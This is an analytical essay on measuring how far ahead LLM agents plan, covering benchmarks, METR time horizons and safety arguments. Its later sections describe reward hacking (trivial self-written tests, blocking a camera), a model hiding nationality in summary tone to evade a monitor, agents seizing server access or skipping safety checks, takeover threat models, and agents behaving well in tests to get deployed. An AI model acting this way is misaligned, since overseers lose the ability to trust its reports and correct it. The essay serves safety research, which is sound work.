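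Even full traces might leave out some of the planning. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Anthropic has found a small internal workspace where Claude holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* reports that the researchers read this space with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Neither report gives the number of steps ahead that Claude can plan, but a model that can reason this way may plan further ahead than its text suggests.

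Outsiders can still test a closed model's choices by giving it traps whose harm appears after two, four, eight or sixteen steps and seeing at what distance it starts to fall into them. The tasks would have to be new, because a model that had seen similar ones in training could avoid the traps from memory. Even then, success at sixteen steps could mean either that the model searched that far ahead or that it recognised a bad position much earlier. The developers have the full traces and the hidden states, so they could repeat the deletion and replacement experiments on the same tasks to find out which it was.

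## Applying the measure to a deployed agent

Companies usually run a language model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line, carries out its tool calls, and returns the results. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, and both can change how far ahead it plans.

### The parts of a controller in an agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel for each night of a three-night trip. The parts of MPC roughly correspond to parts of the agent's work.

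| Part of MPC | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|
| Step | one tool call, such as a price search or a booking |
| State | the bookings made and money left, plus the conversation and notes the model can read |
| Prediction horizon | how many calls away a consequence can be and still affect the current call |
| Control horizon | how many calls the scaffold carries out before the model plans again |
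| Replanning rule | after every call, after a fixed number of calls, or only when a call fails |
| Terminal value | the model's sense of how good a half-finished trip looks |
| Running cost | money, time and computation, if anyone has said how to weigh them |

The result depends on what the researcher counts as a step. Many agents can write a script that makes ten calls at once. If an agent looks ten calls ahead in a 40-call task, Trimborn's θ is 0.20. If the researcher counts scripts instead, the task has four steps, the agent looks one step ahead, and θ is 0.

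Other differences are harder to handle. An MPC controller throws away the unused part of each plan, but a language model's old plans stay in the conversation, where it can read them again. An agent might think carefully once, write "keep 140 for Sunday", and then make every booking by following that note. To find out whether it is still looking ahead on Saturday, a researcher could delete the note first. (The model may also ignore its own notes, as the language models in the four-in-a-row study mostly ignored the deeper lines they wrote out.)

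Some agents also keep memory files from earlier tasks. A line such as "check the last night's price before booking the first" works like a terminal value learned from experience. Two agents with the same model but different files could therefore have different effective horizons.

A controller's goal normally stays fixed, but users change their minds. If the traveller cancels Sunday, an agent that did not plan for Sunday does no worse than one that did. A test should therefore either keep the goal fixed or state how likely it is to change, so that the best plan can allow for it.

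The biggest difference is that nobody gives the agent a cost function. A user who asks for a room "somewhere nice, not too expensive" hasn't specified how much more they would pay for a nicer one. Until someone specifies that, there is no best plan and so no performance loss to measure. A researcher can put a scoring rule in the prompt, but other factors may still influence the model's choices.

### One call at a time, or the whole plan first

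Most tool-calling agents choose one call, look at the result and then choose the next. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with an agent that writes out all its calls first. The scaffold then carries them out, and the model plans again only if a call fails, for example by returning nothing. Both versions had the same tools and examples and nearly identical prompts. They could make up to 30 calls per question and retry up to eight times after failures.

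The researchers used 2,044 questions about structured databases and 1,000 that required searching Wikipedia. One question is whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. Answering it takes four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent company, and compare the two companies.

Every configuration was run three times with each of four models. The accuracies below are simple averages over the five datasets, and the last column gives the range across those datasets.

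| Model | Accuracy, one call at a time | Accuracy, whole plan first | Input tokens used one call at a time, relative to whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.1% | 67.7% | 1.4 to 3.2 times |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.6% | 69.5% | 1.3 to 3.7 times |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | 75.7% | 1.8 to 4.6 times |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.1% | 77.2% | 1.9 to 4.7 times |

In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the two versions were within four percentage points of each other. Planning one call at a time used more input because the model processed its instructions, the tool descriptions and the earlier results again before every call. GPT-5-mini also produced 1.4 to 2.2 times as much output when it planned this way, but the other three models produced less.

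Gemini-3-Flash did worse when it planned one call at a time, partly because it got stuck. On the Wikipedia questions, it repeated an identical call at least once in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% when it planned the whole task. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable, these figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a complete new plan after a failure pushes the model to change its approach instead of repeating itself.

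Questions with longer chains of dependent calls were harder for both versions. If writing the whole plan helped with long chains, the version that did so should have gained an advantage as the chains grew. It clearly gained one in only two of twelve comparisons.

The tasks probably explain most of this. Looking something up in a database doesn't change it, so after a failed call the agent only has to retry. The question largely determines which calls to make, which leaves few plausible mistakes. Both versions also have the same record of what has happened after a failure. Similarly, a controller whose window covers the whole task does equally well whether it carries out one step of each plan or the whole plan, provided nothing unexpected happens.

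The experiment also changes the control horizon more clearly than the prediction horizon, although Otani and colleagues describe the one-call agent as simulating only one step ahead. The prompt limited that agent to one action at a time but didn't prevent it from reasoning about later actions. In one published example, Gemini-3-Flash was already reasoning about the final comparison before it made its first search.

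The results therefore support writing the plan first as a default for well-defined lookups, because it uses less compute. Otani and colleagues expect that planning one call at a time may still be better for exploration or in very uncertain environments. An agent that replans only after a call fails won't replan when a call succeeds but returns the wrong company's employee count.

### Budgets that bind the whole plan

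Unlike lookups, bookings use up money that later steps may need. Suppose the traveller has 300 for three nights. On Friday and Saturday, a comfortable room costs 150 a night and a basic one costs 80. On Sunday, the only room left costs 140.

An agent that considers one night at a time books comfortable rooms on Friday and Saturday and has nothing left for Sunday. With a two-night window, it still books the comfortable room on Friday, because two of them fit the budget. On Saturday it sees Sunday's price, but it has only 150 left, and a basic room would leave 70, which is too little for Sunday. Like the driver who saw the tree too late, it can no longer avoid the problem. It needs a three-night window to book basic rooms on Friday and Saturday and cover all three nights for exactly 300.

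Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, built a benchmark around constraints of this kind. Its tasks include planning trips of several days and shopping for several products, with limits on time or money that apply to the whole plan. The agents also have to look for information they haven't been given and satisfy smaller constraints along the way. Zhang and colleagues report that even frontier agents struggled. (They presented the work in July 2026, so newer agents may do better.)

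An agent can score low on such tasks for reasons other than a short horizon. It could overspend because it never looked up Sunday's price or added up the prices wrongly, rather than because it considered only one night. To isolate the effect of the horizon, a researcher could put all the prices in the prompt and change only which night is expensive.

### Human working time is a different horizon

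A well-known measure of AI agents also uses the word "horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *task-completion time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes with a given probability. Length here means how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which this non-profit research group in Berkeley updates as it tests new models, describes how to estimate it. For each agent, the researchers fit a curve of the form

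$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = a - b\log_2 t,$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing it. The 50% horizon is the time at which $p(t)$ is one half, or $2^{a/b}$. If $b$ is 0.7, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 10 hours.

This calculation doesn't measure how many steps ahead the agent looked. It doesn't give the agent's running time either, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes such horizons as summaries of success against difficulty "rather than measurements of a mechanism".

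Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The new tests also include work that requires judgment and is hard to check quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although their ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

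A horizon of a work week is much less precise than it sounds. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added much longer tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper warns against treating such figures as exact. He or she also notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception.

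The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if these times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal steps on this scale may not mean equal gains in ability, which was also a problem with θ. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty rise at different rates for short and long tasks, and found that it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. They don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but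 they think extending the measure beyond tasks of about 30 hours would be difficult, and see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same pattern.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks in one of the main test suites carry some risk that models saw them, or parts of their solutions, in training. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted curve almost guarantees a steady trend. But the fit doesn't use models' release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the curve alone can't determine how fast horizons grow.

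*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Part of that gap may arise because Naam derives the estimates from models' scores on a different index.

### A week of work with one step of foresight

An agent can have a long task-completion time horizon and still look only one step ahead. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Suppose a repair job needs 200 fixes that each take a person 12 minutes, or 40 hours in total. The agent runs the tests, fixes the first error, and runs them again, without considering the second error until it appears.

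Suppose each fix is right 99% of the time. If the agent gets no feedback and one wrong fix ruins the job, its chance of finishing all 200 fixes is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Now suppose the tests catch every wrong fix immediately and the agent gets one more try, with the same chance of success. A fix then fails only one time in 10,000, and the chance of finishing is 98%. The agent's 50% time horizon rises from about 14 hours of human work to about 1,390, or nearly 35 work weeks, although the agent still looks only one fix ahead.

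This depends on the agent trying something new after a failure, which Gemini-3-Flash often didn't do when it searched one call at a time. It also depends on mistakes being easy to undo. If the agent chooses a file format on Monday that can't hold Thursday's data, Monday's tests will all pass without revealing the problem. To avoid redoing the work, the agent has to foresee the problem or have learned from earlier projects which formats to avoid.

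The poor results on judgment tasks are consistent with this explanation, because an agent that designs an evaluation has no quick way to test whether people will find it useful. But such work also requires knowledge and taste, so the results don't establish that the agents had short planning horizons.

### Measuring the agent's effective horizon

Measuring the planning horizon directly requires tasks whose best solution the researcher can compute. One example is a simulated production line with 20 machines, where a part moves one machine per step. The agent orders the part through a tool. A cheap part saves 10 compared with a standard one, but on half the lines it later jams a machine, which costs 40.

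The prompt contains a manual with one page per machine, and each page describes only how that machine changes the part. The agent has all the information it needs, but has to trace the part from machine to machine to find a jam. A short program can trace the part exactly, so the researcher knows the right order for every line.

The researcher then varies the delay between the order and the jam, keeping the costs and the length of the manual the same. Each jamming line has a corresponding safe line that is identical up to the machine where the jam would occur. The safe lines show whether the agent detects jams or just avoids cheap parts. The table gives invented results for 50 lines of each kind at each delay.

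| Delay before the jam (steps) | Orders a standard part on jamming lines | Orders a standard part on safe lines | Average loss per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 41 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 14 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 13.4 |

An $N$-step planner, counting the order as its first step, sees a jam if the delay is at most $N-1$. If it sees none, it orders the cheap part. If planners are allowed occasional mistakes at a fixed rate, those with windows of 5 to 8 steps fit best. Their predictions differ from 62 of the 500 orders, compared with 84 for windows of 9 to 16 steps and 94 for windows of 3 or 4. To narrow the range, the researcher would need to test delays of 5, 6 and 7. Raising the cost of a jam would help check for discounting, as with the distant prize offered to the investor.

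An agent that always ordered the standard part would lose only 5 per line on average. This agent loses more than twice that at delays of 8 and 16 because its terminal value treats whatever it can't see as safe. Since half the lines jam, it would do better to assign an untraced cheap part an expected cost of 20.

At a delay of four steps, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1.5 to 4.9 if each result comes from a different line. Generating new lines is better than repeating old ones, which would add much less information. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, the runs of one AI system on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

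The researcher next repeats the test with other scaffolds, for example by changing the replanning rule, removing the memory file, or deleting old plans between calls. Access to a command line may matter most, because the agent could write a program that traces a part through 1,000 machines. The deployed agent would then have a very long horizon, even if the model had a short one without the program.

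The researcher should also test the agent alongside other agents. For example, a second buyer could send parts down the same line, and some jams could occur only when both buyers order cheap parts. If the second buyer follows a known rule, a program can still compute the first agent's best reply. Repeating the test with second buyers that look 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead would show how much the result depends on the other buyer's planning horizon.

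Several results would suggest that the test had failed to measure foresight:

- The agent often makes mistakes at a delay of one step, which probably means that it has misunderstood the rules.
- It still does badly when the manual says outright which parts will jam. Its difficulty may then be with long prompts.
- Its success never falls with delay. It may have found a shortcut or seen similar tasks before, or the delays may be too short.
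- The estimate changes when the researcher renames the machines or rewords the manual.
- The agent ran out of tokens or obtained a good score by cheating. METR checks its own runs for both.
- The same procedure gives the wrong horizons for simulated planners whose horizons the researcher knows.

Researchers have tried many of these steps separately. Otani and colleagues varied how often agents replan. Wang and colleagues built questions with tempting first steps and known good alternatives, and Chen and colleagues fitted planners to language models' moves in a board game. Huang and colleagues varied the other players' horizons, but they studied simulated controllers. No published study appears to have varied the delay for a deployed tool-using agent while holding the rest of the task fixed, then fitted an effective horizon and reported the loss with its uncertainty. No one seems to have made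 such a measurement both with and without other agents present, either.

### When nobody can compute the equilibrium

The exact Nash equilibrium is at the top of Trimborn's scale, but for most real deployments nobody can compute it. An agent that buys goods online deals with sellers, other buyers and perhaps their agents. To find an equilibrium, a researcher would need to know what each of them wants, knows and can do, and how the market responds. Usually nobody has written down even the buying agent's goals in enough detail.

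The calculation would be far too large in most cases anyway. With the 27 tools and 30 calls allowed for some database questions, a single agent has about $10^{43}$ possible sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The calculation can be shortened when many sequences lead to the same few states, as on the production line, but a conversation or a large body of code rarely has that structure. Even a complete calculation could leave several equilibria to choose from.

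One substitute is the best known policy, whether it comes from a person, another agent or a specialised program. If it scores 92 on a task and the agent scores 85, the agent's loss is at least 7. The optimum might be higher, so the true loss could be larger. Ignoring one of the constraints, such as check-in times, can give an easier problem that the researcher can solve exactly. If the best possible score on that problem is 97, the loss is at most 12. (The researcher should retest the best policy on new tasks, since the winner among many candidates may partly have been lucky.)

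Another substitute is a copy of the same agent that searches longer before each call, for example by trying out more plans in a copy of the environment. The difference between the two agents' results estimates what more search would gain. The copy may share the original's mistaken beliefs, so a small difference doesn't mean the agent is close to optimal. The copy could even do worse, as the courier did when he looked further ahead after only two visits to the port.

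With several agents, the researcher can also use the longer-searching copy to test whether they are in equilibrium. The researcher replaces one agent with its copy and runs everything again. If the copy earns 46 where the original earned 40, the original could have gained at least 6 by changing only its own strategy, so the group wasn't in equilibrium. The other agents have to run live instead of replaying their recorded actions, because the definition of equilibrium holds their strategies fixed, and those strategies may respond to what the copy does. If the copy gains nothing, the group may still not be in equilibrium, because some other change of strategy might earn more.

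## What a short horizon implies for safety

Some people think a short planning horizon makes an agent safer, because gathering money, access or influence usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. Others think it makes the agent more dangerous, because its plans don't account for harm that occurs beyond the horizon.

A short horizon protects only against a planner acquiring power that has a high upfront cost. Suppose the asset in the investment example, which costs 5 and then returns 1 at every later step of a 100-step job, is access to more of a company's servers. A planner without a terminal value would acquire it only with a horizon of at least 7 steps. If the access cost only 0.5, a horizon of 2 steps would be enough.

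### A proposal to ban long-term planners

In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors proposed in *Science* that governments restrict "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs), systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, quotes their central demand: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs".

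Cohen summarised the argument in a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus. It concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. A very advanced agent trained this way would probably be very good at maximising reward. Truly maximising reward means removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. The argument depends on a long horizon, because taking control is a lot of work for little gain if the agent counts only the next few rewards.

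Cohen wants to ban such agents rather than test them, because nobody can safely give one a real chance to escape to see whether it would. A fake chance works as a test only until an agent is capable enough to recognise it. Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless agents, and suggests using the amount of training computation as a rough indicator of which systems are capable enough to worry about. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt.

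Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that training computation does not account for planning the agent does while running. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. In the simplest version, agents may take $T$ actions once people know that sequences of up to $T-1$ carry very low risk. This limits something closer to the control horizon than the prediction horizon. An agent that stops for inspection after ten actions may have chosen all ten for their effects next month, although the inspection gives someone a chance to notice.

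The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) disputes the premise about reward. It argues that in psychology, reinforcement makes a response more likely, and the learner need not value or seek the reward. This is a fair objection to the claim that advanced reinforcement learners will try to seize their own reward, but it is less reassuring about what they will do instead. If taking server access led to higher rewards in training, the agent will tend to take it, whether or not it values reward.

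Cohen has also proposed a design that shortens the agent's task instead of its look-ahead. The agent works with one person in a sealed room, and pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside can affect the rewards the agent is maximising. Like the minister who will leave office in two years, this agent may foresee its whole task and be indifferent to anything beyond it. Cohen concedes that the sealed room would make the agent inconvenient for many uses.

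### Taking foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), shorten the horizon during training. They aim to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes two or more steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the reward at that step and all the rewards that follow. MONA changes this as follows:

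1. The agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives an immediate reward $r^I(s,a)$.
2. An overseer predicts how useful the action will prove for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This prediction is the approval, $r^A(s,a)$.
3. The training adjusts the action using only $r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$. Rewards from later steps never flow back to it.
4. The agent moves on, and the same thing happens at the next step.

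In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests, and this rating counted a tenth as much as the share of tests the code passed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the code passes 80% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all. Under ordinary training, the totals are 0.09 + 0.80 = 0.89 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the rating to adjust the test-writing step, so it favours thorough tests, by 0.09 to 0.08.

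The real models behaved much like this. When asked for code to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. It then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. MONA scored lower on the tests the models wrote for themselves, but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

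In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA avoids trivial tests at all, since they are correct and the rater was supposed to check correctness. Lindner thought the rater probably also favoured broader tests a little, and said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If both tests had received 0.9 in the invented example, MONA would have given the model no reason to prefer either. MONA removes the later payoff from hacking, but something else still has to make the honest action score at least slightly higher.

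The second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model first summarised each application, under a monitor that penalised references to nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA got about that. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which the monitor didn't catch. When the researchers switched the nationalities and left everything else alone, its score fell sharply, while MONA's did not. (In one run they accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it in the tone. The penalty was probably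 not what made it hide.)

In the third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon from 1 step to the full 50. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid, where a camera ended the task as soon as it detected the box going in. An agent that blocked the camera first could score again. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. As the researchers made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents trained with some intermediate horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

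Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural network on this task. Ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. MONA hacked in none and did the intended task in 99.9%. MONA's approval signal came from a policy already known to be ideal, which real overseers don't have, so Heath also trained simple classifiers to supply it. The best of these runs also had no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is still very weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

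The safety of one-step training depends on how the overseer judges each action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. Hacking came back, because the agent learned to write summaries that nudged the copy towards the answer that nationality predicted. Approval based on the overseer's own predictions can also fail, as in an example Filan takes from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because it expects the finished book to sell well, not realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. One-step training then rewards the first step in a long and harmful plan.

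MONA also gives up some performance. The approval acts as a terminal value, so the agent can act with as much foresight as its overseer has, but it misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that at first baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on systems of the time, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and fix.

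### Harm that arrives after the window ends

Suppose the agent with the 100-step job should also run a safety check at every step. Skipping a check gains it 1 point now and loses it 10 points eight steps later. A planner without a terminal value needs a horizon of at least 9 steps to include that loss in its plan.

| Horizon (steps) | Pays for extra server access? | Skips safety checks? | Net result from skipping |
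|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | no | all 100 | −820 |
| 7 or 8 | yes | all 100 | −820 |
| 9 to 100 | yes | only the last 8 | +8 |

Skipping every check saves 100, but 92 of the resulting costs arrive before the job ends. Replanning never corrects this, because with a horizon of 5 the agent's plan first includes each cost four steps before it arrives, when it is too late to run the check.

No horizon in the table produces an agent that both leaves the servers alone and runs its checks. When the horizon is lengthened from 6 to 9, the agent skips far fewer checks but no longer leaves the servers alone. With different delays, a horizon in between might avoid both problems, but only if harm showed up sooner than the benefits of power, and there is no general reason to expect that.

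The bottom row isn't entirely safe either. The last eight skipped checks will impose a cost of 80 on somebody after the job is over, and even a planner that sees the whole job ignores that cost because its planning stops when the job ends. It would also ignore harm to other people at any point if its costs left that harm out.

A terminal value stops the agent from skipping checks and takes less computation than a longer horizon. If the agent assigns each skipped check a future penalty greater than 1, it runs every check even when it plans only one step ahead. MONA's overseer could supply that penalty, but only if the overseer knows that skipped checks cause trouble later.

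### Why a short search doesn't settle the matter

The language models in the four-in-a-row study mostly chose moves as if they looked about one move ahead. Such models might still be able to carry out long plans, because the planning may have happened in training.

The grid experiment shows this clearly. During training, the method computes the value of each state over some number of later steps and stores it. When the agent acts, it searches only one step ahead, picking the action with the best immediate reward plus stored value. The agent that blocks the camera and the agent that does the job properly therefore both have an *acting horizon* of 1. They differ in their *training horizon*, the number of steps over which later rewards shaped their choices, so measuring only the acting horizon would not distinguish them.

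An agent that plans only one step ahead may have learned to value server access. Fitting artificial planners to its choices might reveal a long effective horizon, but only if the researcher thought to offer it something like server access.

Conversely, a model trained with a short horizon can still make long plans. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. A model may also have picked up aims from other parts of its training. MONA doesn't reward it for pursuing them over many steps, but doesn't remove them. A short training horizon also doesn't rule out long hacks when the first stage is worthwhile on its own. If the server access saved 6 immediately, even a one-step planner would take it and could then use it later.

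The software around the model can also lengthen the acting horizon, as command-line access could on the production line. Osogami describes outside controllers that do the planning and call the model only for parts of the task. Osogami also describes agents that find a plan by slow search and then retrain themselves to carry it out without searching. A test of search depth would detect almost no search in these retrained agents, although they can still carry out the long plan.

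### Evidence for a safety claim based on horizon

The claim "this agent is safe because it plans only five steps ahead" is too vague to test. A testable claim would name the harm, the delay and the whole system, such as "with this scaffold and these memory files, the agent does not pay for server access whose benefits begin more than five steps later".

The production-line test measures whether an agent notices delayed harm. It needs a companion test of whether the agent pursues delayed benefits. That test should offer extra money or access in return for giving something up, vary how long the benefits take to arrive, and make clear that the user doesn't want the agent to accept. An agent that notices late harm and turns down late benefits passes both tests, and a short horizon can't explain its refusal. It must have some other restraint, such as a heavy penalty on unauthorised access, and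 a safety claim should rest on that restraint.

If an agent turns down access but also misses harm that occurs late, it might be turning down the access because its horizon is short. A researcher can check by adding a planning program or giving the agent more time to search. If the agent then starts taking the access, limited search was what had prevented it, and the next upgrade to the scaffold could have the same effect.

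The developer's training records matter as much as these tests. They should include how far back later rewards influenced earlier actions and whether the overseer saw outcomes before giving approval. Evaluators can then swap one detail, as in the loan experiment, to check whether the agent uses information it should ignore.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If an agent turns down access in all 50 independent trials, the true rate at which it accepts could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand.

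Cohen's objection to testing applies here too. An agent that behaves well in a test so that people will deploy it gives up something now for a benefit later. A planner with a short window and no learned values would have no reason to do that, so its good behaviour in the test would be more believable. But the researcher can't assume the agent is that kind of planner, since the test was supposed to establish this. That evidence has to come from training records and experiments on the model's internal states.
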